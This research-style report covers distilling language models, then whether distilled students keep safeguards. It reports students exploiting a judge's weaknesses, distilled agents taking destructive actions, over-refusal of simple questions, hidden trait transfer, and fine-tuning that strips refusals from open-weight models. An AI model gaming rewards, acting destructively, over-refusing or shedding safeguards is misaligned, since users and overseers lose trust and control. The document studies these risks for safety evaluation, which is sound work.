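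KL divergence is not symmetric, so the developer also has to choose its direction. The forward version, D(P‖Q), heavily penalises the student for giving a low probability to text the teacher is likely to write. A small student therefore spreads its probability across everything the teacher might write, and may also give some to text the teacher would almost never produce. The reverse version, D(Q‖P), penalises the student for giving a high probability to text the teacher is unlikely to write. This tends to produce better answers with less variety. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depended on the task.

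The teacher had about 3 billion weights and the students between 77 million and 800 million. On average, on-policy distillation improved the students 2.1 times as much as older distillation methods did on summarising, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic problems. These models are very small by current standards, but on-policy distillation has since improved larger ones too.

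### The teacher as judge or task-writer

A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, by scoring the student's attempts or by writing the tasks. This is distillation only in a loose sense, because the student does not reproduce the teacher's answers.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, as a judge when training its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek-V3 compared pairs of answers to the same question four times, with the answers in random order so that their position would not affect the result. DeepSeek kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and used them to train a separate scoring model, which then rated R1's answers for helpfulness. Alibaba used its older Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to score Qwen3's answers directly, by comparing them with reference answers.

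A teacher model can write tasks so that people don't have to. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues started with ten questions and answers about general knowledge. They repeatedly showed ChatGPT five examples and asked for similar ones, until they had 6,000 more. They used the results for ordinary fine-tuning, but developers can also use questions with checkable answers for reinforcement training.

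A judge gives the student far less information per answer than soft targets do, because a whole answer yields only a score or a preference. But the student can surpass the teacher, since recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. The largest Qwen3 model scored 40.1% on a 2024 mathematics contest without its reasoning mode, against 18.9% for the model that had judged some of its answers. Most of the difference surely came from other parts of the Qwen3 model's training.

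A student can also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, raising its score without giving better answers. DeepSeek saw this when it trained for too long on the scoring model's ratings, so it used those ratings in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement training.

Developers can combine a reward with on-policy distillation. Agarwal and colleagues trained a student to maximise

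(1 − α) × reward − α × divergence from the teacher,

where α sets the balance between the two and a value of 1 means pure distillation. They used it to reduce unsupported claims in summaries while also improving the summaries overall.

### What open weights give a student's developer

The forms of distillation need different things from the teacher, and an API that returns only text cannot provide all of them.

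| Form of distillation | What the teacher must provide | Is a text-only API enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching soft targets on existing text | Probabilities for every possible token at each position | No |
| Training on written answers | Answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them | Yes, though usually without the full reasoning |
| On-policy distillation | Probabilities for text that the student wrote | No |
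| Teacher as judge | A score, or a choice between two answers | Yes |
| Teacher as task-writer | Questions, preferably with answers or automatic tests | Yes |

"Yes" here means only that the method would work, not that the provider's terms allow it.

With open weights, a developer can run the teacher on any text and record the probability it gives to every possible next token. If the teacher has 150,000 possible tokens, a million tokens of text yield 150 billion probabilities, so developers may keep only those of the few most likely tokens at each position. The simplest form of matching requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, which is one reason researchers often choose a teacher and a student from the same family, such as Qwen3.

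Although they still have to pay for the chips, developers who run the teacher themselves also avoid usage limits and the risk of a closed account. That matters for on-policy distillation, in which the teacher has to score the student's new attempts throughout training. In one recipe, from *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026), the student makes four attempts at each of 50,000 questions, which gives the teacher 200,000 answers to score.

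When the teacher is an open-weight reasoning model, the developer can also see its entire reasoning trace, because the model runs on the developer's own machine. Companies with closed reasoning models typically hide the full trace, according to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The brief also notes that authorised distillation can use a teacher's internal activity.

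Earlier versions of the teacher can be useful too. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) tests a technique that needs the teacher as it was before reinforcement training, and *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) uses the base versions of its Qwen3 and Gemma 4 teachers. Comparing a teacher with an earlier version can show which of its behaviours come from the later training. Customers of a closed model rarely get access to these earlier versions.

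Some of the strongest open-weight models have licences that make them easy to use as teachers. Lambert lists DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which is permissive, like the Apache licence that Qwen and gpt-oss use.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its six students

DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, with six smaller models distilled from it. R1 had learned to reason mainly through reinforcement training on mathematics, programming and logic problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek then used R1 to produce about 800,000 training samples and fine-tuned four Qwen and two Llama models on them, without giving these smaller models any reinforcement training.

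The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on a single attempt, averaged over repeated runs. AIME is an American mathematics contest for school students, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion weights | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
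| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement training only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

DeepSeek also tested whether a student could do as well without a teacher. It gave the 32-billion-weight Qwen base model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement training on mathematics, programming and science. That model solved 47.0% of the AIME problems, while the distilled model of the same size solved 72.6% and also did better on the other tests. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective for small models, and that reinforcement training on a small model takes enormous computing power and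 may still produce a worse result.

The comparison favours distillation partly because it leaves out the cost of training the teacher. R1, which has 671 billion weights, went through large-scale reinforcement training before it wrote the solutions used to train its students. A developer who can download R1 gets the benefit of that training free, but one building the first model of its kind has to pay for such training. DeepSeek wrote that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement training.

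### Qwen3 and later work

Qwen3 allows a fairer comparison, because both methods started from the same student. Alibaba released this family of models in April 2025, including two large ones with 235 billion and 32 billion weights and six smaller ones with 0.6 billion to 30 billion. It put the large models through four stages of training after pretraining, and used what it called strong-to-weak distillation for the small ones. The small models trained first on answers written by larger models and then on their own attempts, with one of the two large models as the teacher.

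Alibaba took an 8-billion-weight student that had finished the first of these steps and trained two copies of it on only mathematics and programming questions, one with reinforcement training and the other with on-policy distillation. A GPU hour is one hour of work by one data-centre chip.

| Training of the 8-billion-weight student | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | GPU hours |
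|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's written answers only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 86.4 | Not given |
| Then reinforcement training | 67.6 | 55.5 | 86.9 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 88.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results with a tenth of the computing time. The figures again leave out the computing time used to train the teacher, but Alibaba needed its large models anyway and could spread that time over six students.

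The *Qwen3 Technical Report* also argues that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve at all. With distillation, the share of AIME 2024 problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3%. With reinforcement training instead, it stayed at 90.0%. The contest has 30 problems, so the difference is one problem, and AIME 2025 showed the same pattern. Differences of one problem are weak evidence for a general claim about the two methods.

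Work in 2026 has mostly refined this recipe. The study that scored 200,000 attempts first trained its 4-billion-weight student on 20,000 solutions written by a 30-billion-weight teacher, using forward KL divergence together with the ordinary fine-tuning loss. It then trained the student on its own attempts, using reverse KL divergence. On-policy training can work quickly. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026), a Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion weights raised its average accuracy in mathematics from 11.7% to 30.1% in 250 steps, with a teacher of only 4 billion weights. Two-thirds of that gain came in the first 50 steps.

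Other researchers are trying to reduce the computation needed for the student's attempts, which can be very long. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) compares training on full attempts of up to 16,384 tokens with training on only the opening of each. All these experiments used students far smaller than the leading open-weight models, so they are better evidence about making cheap models than about catching up with the best ones.

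### Why early imitation disappointed

In early 2023, many people thought open models could catch up with ChatGPT simply by training on its answers. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, claimed it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted online.

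Crowd workers compared answers without knowing which model had written them, and they rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. Imitation training brought no comparable improvement on tests of knowledge, programming and problem-solving, and some scores fell. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-weight model scored 20 before training on the conversations and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31.

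The imitation models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model did so 13% of the time before training and 81% after. The trained model's answers were also about as long as ChatGPT's and sounded as authoritative. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge often missed the errors in them.

Narrow imitation worked much better. Training the same 13-billion-weight model on the 6,000 factual questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote raised its score on Natural Questions from 20 to 27, which closed most of the gap. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly helps a model use what it learned in pretraining, so a small amount of imitation can't make up for a weak base model. In their experiments, using a larger base model improved results far more than adding imitation data. They also warned that training a model on answers it has no basis for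 knowing may teach it to guess.

They acknowledged trying only fairly simple methods. They had no long reasoning traces to train on and did not use the teacher as a judge.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, studied distillation in pretraining, where the student learns from the teacher's soft targets on ordinary text instead of predicting the actual next tokens. They used teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights and up to 512 billion tokens of text. From the results they derived a formula for the student's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts new text. In outline it is

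L_S = L_T + g × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ.

L_S is the student's loss and L_T the teacher's. N is the number of weights in the student, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B, α, β and γ are constants estimated from the experiments. The bracket shrinks as the student grows or gets more data, so a large enough student with enough data reaches a loss close to the teacher's. The formula predicted the results to within about 1%.

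The factor g depends on how strong the teacher is compared with the student, and it grows as the teacher improves. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term but raises the second. The student benefits up to a point, after which a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss, and that the gap reflects a difference in learning ability, not just in size. A student could even outperform its teacher when it was the stronger learner.

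They also found that distillation beats ordinary pretraining if a suitable teacher already exists or will have other uses, and if the student's training budget stays below a threshold that rises with the student's size. With enough data and computing power, ordinary pretraining always catches up. A developer who would have to train a teacher just to make one student would do better to train the student directly. Open weights therefore make distillation more attractive, because someone else has already paid to train the teacher.

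These results concern how well a model predicts ordinary English web text, so they do not show at what point training on reasoning traces stops helping.

### Which limits reasoning distillation overcame

A model can learn more than style from another model's written answers. In 2023, training models to imitate other models' answers had left their scores on problem-solving tests flat, but fine-tuning on R1's solutions later produced a 32-billion-weight model that solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult mathematics contest. The answers in that contest are either right or wrong, so a confident tone could not have raised the score.

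Several things had changed by then, and no experiment separates their effects. R1's solutions included its reasoning, so the students could learn how to break up a problem and check their work. There were 800,000 samples, many more than in the 2023 experiments. The base models were also much stronger, which fits the earlier conclusion that the base model matters most. R1's students also support that conclusion, since the distilled Qwen model with 32 billion weights did slightly better on AIME than the distilled Llama model with 70 billion, although both had learned from the same teacher.

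Knowledge seems harder to pass on than methods of reasoning. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but scored only 33.8% on the science questions, against GPT-4o's 49.9%. Alibaba's 8-billion-weight student gained 19.4 points on AIME 2024 from on-policy distillation but only 1.9 on the test of general knowledge. It had less room to improve on that test, and it had trained only on mathematics and programming. Still, both results fit the evidence that models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining. A small student may also lack the capacity to store all of a large teacher's knowledge.

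It is less clear whether on-policy methods have overcome the capacity gap. Reverse KL divergence should help, because it lets a small student concentrate on a few good ways of answering rather than match everything the teacher might write. But researchers still often pair small students with modest teachers, though this could be only to save money. For example, *On-Policy Delta Distillation* uses a 4-billion-weight teacher for its 1.7-billion-weight student, and a 30-billion-weight teacher for its larger Qwen3 students.

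A student that only imitates its teacher can, at best, roughly match it. All six of R1's students scored below R1 on every test in the table. DeepSeek expected reinforcement training after distillation to improve them substantially, but left that work to others. Toner told the Senate committee that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of a developer's work but cannot copy a model wholesale. The developer still needs a capable base model, the computing power to train it and, to surpass the teacher, a way of improving the student that does not depend on the teacher's answers.

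## Does a distilled model keep the teacher's safeguards?

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training on Claude's answers without permission, and warned that models built this way are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that American developers build. The post contains no safety measurements of any distilled model. Other evidence supports part of the claim. Distillation cannot copy filters that sit outside the teacher's weights, and a student trained only on harmless answers usually doesn't learn the teacher's refusals. But the student may already refuse some requests, and its developer can train it to refuse more.

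R1's students learned to solve mathematics problems by training on R1's solutions. A student learns refusals from its teacher the same way, but only if the training data include refusals. A disposition is a general tendency, such as favouring one animal or deleting files when archiving them would be enough. Under some conditions, a student picks up its teacher's dispositions, including unintended ones, from data that have no visible connection with them.

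### Why refusals get lost

A developer who wants a student to write code asks the teacher about code, and few of those questions call for a refusal. If 400 of 800,000 training answers are refusals, the student can imitate its teacher very well on average while learning almost nothing from those refusals. A filter that discards solutions with wrong final answers, like the one Alibaba used for Qwen3, would throw out refusals too.

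A student model cannot learn its teacher's classifiers, because when a classifier blocks an answer, the person collecting training data gets nothing to train on. This also applies to authorised distillation, so a company that distils its own model has to put filters around the student again.

Blocking some of the teacher's answers can also keep some abilities from passing to the student, but this protection is incomplete. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that answers from a well-safeguarded model can still help another model gain harmful abilities.

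Many student models have already been trained to refuse harmful requests. Distillation can damage that training, as can ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data. If a student complies with more harmful requests after distillation, the cause may be distillation in particular or further training in general, and distinguishing between them requires a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Safety scores before and after

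DeepSeek-R1's six students are the best-known distilled models. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), from the telecoms company China Unicom, compared them with instruction-tuned models of the same size and family. The tests were multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content and open questions that a model should decline. In each cell below, the first percentage is for the instruction-tuned model and the second is for R1's student.

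| Model | Risky content recognised | Questions refused | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 51.5 → 54.4 | 59.0 → 59.0 | 15.8 → 7.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 70.0 → 66.5 | 64.2 → 60.5 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 69.2 → 76.5 | 60.7 → 59.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 91.6 → 81.9 | 63.9 → 59.4 | 0.0 → 1.3 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 87.7 → 82.1 | 63.7 → 62.9 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
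| Llama, 70 billion | 87.4 → 82.6 | 52.5 → 55.1 | 6.9 → 3.5 |

The China Unicom team describes an overall decline in safety. Four of the six students recognised less of the risky content, but four also gave fewer harmful replies. The team also treats the instruction-tuned models as the students' starting points, whereas DeepSeek's paper on R1 lists versions without instruction training for five of the six. Those five probably refused few requests even before distillation.

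R1, the teacher, also did not reliably refuse harmful requests. The China Unicom team cites an attack test by Cisco's Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania in which R1 gave harmful answers to all 50 requests. These results are therefore weak evidence about students of a teacher that refuses reliably.

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, found a much larger loss. When they compared distilled reasoning models with instruction-tuned counterparts on requests written to get past refusals, the safety score fell from 80% to 20%. The harder requests may explain much of the difference from the China Unicom results, because a model can decline a blunt question and still answer a cleverly worded one.

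*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test, because its students had refusal training before distillation. Each student's teacher was a larger model from the same family, with 7 to 9 billion weights, and the training instructions were harmless. The researchers also trained copies of the students on the same instructions without a teacher. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests from the HarmBench test that succeeded.

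| Student | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion weights | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

Distillation made all three students less safe, but so did ordinary fine-tuning, and for Qwen the two reduced safety by about the same amount. On a second test, Gemma's rate rose from 16.0% to 51.4% with distillation and to 53.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. When the training text was laid out differently, distillation left Qwen's HarmBench rate almost unchanged at 17.8%, though Llama's still reached 29.8%.

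Distillation may do some extra damage. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) looked at questions that invite a stereotype but whose correct answer is "unknown". It reports that a distilled Gemma model with 2 billion weights switched from "unknown" to the stereotype 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points more often than a copy trained on human answers to the same questions.

Few studies test the teacher, the student and the student's untuned base model together. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (Jahan and Sun, 2025) tested all three and found the student less safe than both of the others. The student, which has 8 billion weights, gave unsafe answers to 86% of adversarial requests, compared with 66% for its 7-billion-weight teacher and 46% for its base model.

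### Teaching refusals on purpose

A student can learn refusals from another model's examples, much as it would in ordinary refusal training. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that training a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on safety data written by Qwen3-8B improved its safety by 25.3% but made its reasoning noticeably worse. The China Unicom team fine-tuned R1 and its six students on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety with reasoning. Refusals rose by about 18%, and reasoning did not decline significantly.

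A developer can also distil the reasoning behind a refusal. The teacher receives a request together with the relevant safety policy, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. The student trains on both without seeing the policy, so that it learns to recall the policy itself. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested this with seven teachers and six students of 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Larger teachers gave safer answers themselves but did not reliably produce safer students. Weak teachers also reduced students' general ability. One student with 14 billion weights lost about half its score on general tests after learning from a teacher with 1.5 billion.

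Pathmanathan and Huang traced the student's remaining unsafe answers to the model it was before distillation. When the student gave an unsafe answer, its word probabilities were closer to that earlier model's. The new behaviour was also inconsistent, and many requests that drew an unsafe answer on one attempt drew safe ones on more than half of eight attempts. Choosing the one of the eight answers least like the old model's behaviour cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average, though producing eight answers for every request takes a lot of computation.

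Training a student model on a safe model's refusals can make the student less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, collected replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful requests in ten languages and trained three students on them. On a separate test, o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of requests. After training, the rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B. It also rose from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama-3-8B, but that could be chance.

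The most likely cause is the kind of refusal o1-mini gave. By an automatic count, 57% of its replies were simple refusals, while 33% discussed a sensitive subject carefully without becoming unsafe. A small student may learn to discuss such subjects without learning to be careful. When the researchers removed the borderline replies, the unsafe rate fell for two of the three students. All three had also become worse at school mathematics, so even well-chosen refusals need to be mixed with other training material.

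### Models that may have learned from Claude

Anthropic's warning concerns far larger students and a teacher that refuses much more reliably than R1. Companies have tested models from the developers Anthropic accused. According to TechRepublic's *Chinese AI Models Are Rising Fast. Should You Trust Them?*, the testing company Holistic AI rated more than 99% of responses from both Claude 4.5 and MiniMax M2 as safe, compared with 94% from DeepSeek v3.2 and 81% from Moonshot's Kimi K2. Ubicloud, a cloud company, found that a later Kimi model matched Claude on well-known safety tests, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored well below them.

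These scores are evidence against the claim that all such models lack safeguards. They don't show where the safeguards came from, since MiniMax and Moonshot could have done their own refusal training, and it is unclear which of these models learned from Claude. A comparison with a model known to be distilled from Claude would be more useful. The website AI Productivity reports that a Qwen model distilled from Claude did worse on safety than the original Qwen, but this account is second-hand.

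The most serious test concerned cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write attack code or carry out offensive operations. But Kimi K3 was less capable than the best American models. It reached step 17 of AISI's 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models, which the institutes tested with external safeguards switched off.

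The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the model's weakness in cybersecurity. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of that work. This is a guess, and Moonshot may have put less effort into cybersecurity. If the guess is right, Claude's filters limited what Kimi K3 could learn, even though Kimi K3 did not inherit them.

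Anthropic is certainly right about the filters and monitoring around Claude. It is probably also right about refusals if a developer copies only coding and agent work, which is mostly what Anthropic says it observed, and does no safety training afterwards. But the developer chooses whether to do that training. The student learns the same things whether or not the distillation was authorised.

### Subliminal learning

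Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that a student can also pick up traits that are not visible in its training data. In their best-known experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any reply that contained anything but properly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student started from the same model as the teacher, but without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls more often than it had before fine-tuning, and more often than a control student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher.

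The same happened with other animals, and with code and written reasoning in place of numbers. Some teachers passed on misaligned behaviour, a general tendency to give harmful or hostile answers. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In an open-weight Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the effect appeared for only some animals.

They also proved a theorem about a simplified case. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and one small training step changes the teacher's weights by Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on some set of inputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ, and

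Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the teacher's step increased its preference for owls, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers moves it the same way or, to a first approximation, has no effect. This argument requires both models to start from the same weights. Otherwise, Δ describes a change to a different network, and the student's step need not resemble it. The theorem also guarantees only the direction of the student's step, which may be far too small to change what the student says.

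Later experiments confirmed the effect but found it uneven. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) extended the work to politicians. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. For three animals, training on numbers from a teacher that favoured the animal made the student choose it less often, and a Ministral model with 8 billion weights showed almost no effect for any trait. A simple classifier trained to distinguish the panda teacher's numbers from ordinary ones did barely better than chance, so a developer would be unlikely to spot the problem by inspecting the data.

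*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how numbers can carry a preference. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. To reproduce those numbers, the student learns a similar shift, which also affects its answers about animals. Undoing the shift removed more than half of the preference. Another model represents the same animal by a different direction, so the shift does not give it the preference. This fits a finding described in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) that the effect does not appear when teacher and student come from different starting models.

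The effect may also depend on the training method. Blank and colleagues found it only with low-rank training such as LoRA. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it disappeared with full fine-tuning and weakened sharply when the standing instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those used in training. Wolves appeared in 50% of one Qwen student's answers under the original instructions and 13% without them, against a starting rate of 9%. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trained the GPT models, so no one outside the company can check whether the original results had the same cause.

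Distillation may pass on harmful habits as well as harmless preferences, such as a favourite animal. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) gave a teacher model a habit of deleting things. They discarded every record of its work on safe tasks that mentioned deletion, then trained student models on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, a Llama student with 8 billion weights took a destructive first action 35.5% of the time, up from 1.2% before the training. For a Qwen student with 32 billion weights, the rate rose from 6.6% to 22.8%.

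Part of this increase came from training on short plans of any kind. Dang and colleagues tested this by training another student on a teacher with the same training format but no destructive habit. When agents could look around before acting, the general effect vanished but the inherited habit remained. The student permanently destroyed something in 34% of its attempts, against 6% for the original model. The filter itself may have passed on the habit. In one run it left only 64 of 400 records, and an auditor who reads records one at a time can't see which ones are missing.

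Companies that copy Claude from outside do not start from Claude's weights, so this hidden route should matter little to them. Their models can still pick up any tendency that shows in Claude's answers. The risk is greater for a developer who uses one version of a model to write training data for another, but the evidence for this comes from small models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (October 2026) again used only open models with a shared starting point and left closed frontier models to future work.

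### What to test after distilling

According to *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026), developers usually check whether a student kept the teacher's abilities but not whether it kept the teacher's safe behaviour. A developer should run the same safety tests on the teacher, the student before distillation and the finished student, and preferably also on a copy of the student trained without a teacher. The results would show whether the student failed to learn the teacher's refusals or lost its own, two problems that need different fixes.

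As after any fine-tuning, the tests should cover harmless requests as well as harmful ones. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) warns against checking only for the wording of refusals, which a student can copy without learning when to refuse. In an extreme case found by Kini and colleagues, models trained on written reasoning declined 83% of simple questions about whether an action was wrong, up from 0.5%. The tests should also include requests designed to get past refusals, in every language the model will be used in.

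Tests of agents need to cover what they do as well as what they say, in a sandbox where several actions would be reasonable and some are irreversible. Results can vary between repeated training runs even more than they did in the fine-tuning experiments. Dang and colleagues' figure of 35.5% came from three runs that ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%. Tests should also vary the standing instructions, because a trait can stay hidden under one set and appear under another.

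To settle Anthropic's claim, researchers would need to train a large student of a leading closed model on known data, then compare the finished product with and without refusal training at the end. No controlled study has done this. The students in those studies were far smaller than Kimi K3, with at most 70 billion weights and mostly fewer than 15 billion. Anthropic could run much of the experiment itself by distilling Claude into an open-weight model, using the kinds of requests it detected, and publishing the model's safety scores before and after distillation.

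## How well do safeguards hold once the weights are public?

Once a model's weights are public, anyone can try to remove its safeguards, whether it learned them from a teacher model or from its developer's refusal training. Researchers who try usually succeed, and the model usually keeps most of its ability. It is less clear how much harm has followed. Strong evidence shows that offenders use modified image models to make child abuse material. For terrorism and cyberattacks, the evidence mostly shows that people can get models that will help, and the confirmed attacks do not show that anyone needed a modified model.

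### Why some safeguards last longer than others

How long a safeguard lasts depends mainly on where it is. Filters around the model are the weakest once the weights are public, because people who download the model can run it without the filters, which takes no skill.

Refusal training changes the weights, so its effects come with every download. But it mostly changes how the model responds to requests and leaves the information it learned in place. A model that refuses to explain how a toxin spreads usually still contains that information. Someone who removes the refusals doesn't have to add dangerous information, so removal takes much less work than training a dangerous model from scratch.

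Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data is the hardest safeguard to undo. If a developer removes texts on dangerous biology, the model may agree to help but still give useless answers. To change that, a user has to supply the missing knowledge, which takes data, computing power and often expertise. Casper and colleagues conclude from recent experiments that filtering holds up better when it covers a whole field of science. It is less effective for niche topics, or for general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests, and one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. Cybersecurity is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

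Even a safeguard that relies on the model lacking certain knowledge is only an obstacle. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make doing so burdensome.

### Accuracy times compliance

A model gives dangerous help only if it knows enough and is willing to answer. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combined the two in one number:

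effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological, chemical or cyber weapons that a model answers correctly. The questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives a score, and the safety gap is the difference between the released model's score and its score after someone has removed its safeguards.

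The numbers in this table are invented to show how the product works.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Accuracy × compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, as released | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Small, without refusals | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Large, as released | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Large, without refusals | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The gap is 0.43 for the small model and about 0.69 for the large one. Both refused equally often at release and lost their refusals to the same degree, so the large model's gap is wider only because that model contains more knowledge.

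Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI found this pattern in two families of models, Llama 3 (1 billion to 405 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 72 billion). Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. The released Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while the modified ones complied with up to 95%. Removing the refusals hardly changed accuracy, so refusal training had suppressed the knowledge without erasing it.

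The product stayed below 0.05 for most of the released Llama models. The exception was a 70-billion-weight model that complied more often to begin with. A developer who tested only the released versions would see little increase in danger between a model that runs on a phone and one that needs a rack of data-centre chips. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI did study worst-case versions of gpt-oss before releasing it the following month.

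The product is a rough measure. It assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on harmless questions about the same subject, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the danger. Each question has four options, so a model that complied with every request but guessed every answer would still score about 0.25. Picking the right option is also much easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work.

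Removing safeguards can also make a model worse in ways the accuracy figure doesn't measure. Some of the modified Llama models gave worse answers to harmless questions, with quality scores typically 10 to 30 percentage points lower, though the loss was smaller in larger models. Others lost almost nothing. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, note that their datasets were small and that broader ones might give different results.

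### Twenty-one models under tampering

The models in that study had ordinary refusal training, not designed to withstand tampering. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also tested models with defences meant to make refusals harder to remove. It applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. Seven of the nine simulated deliberate attempts to remove safeguards, and the other two simulated harmless customisation that weakens safeguards by accident.

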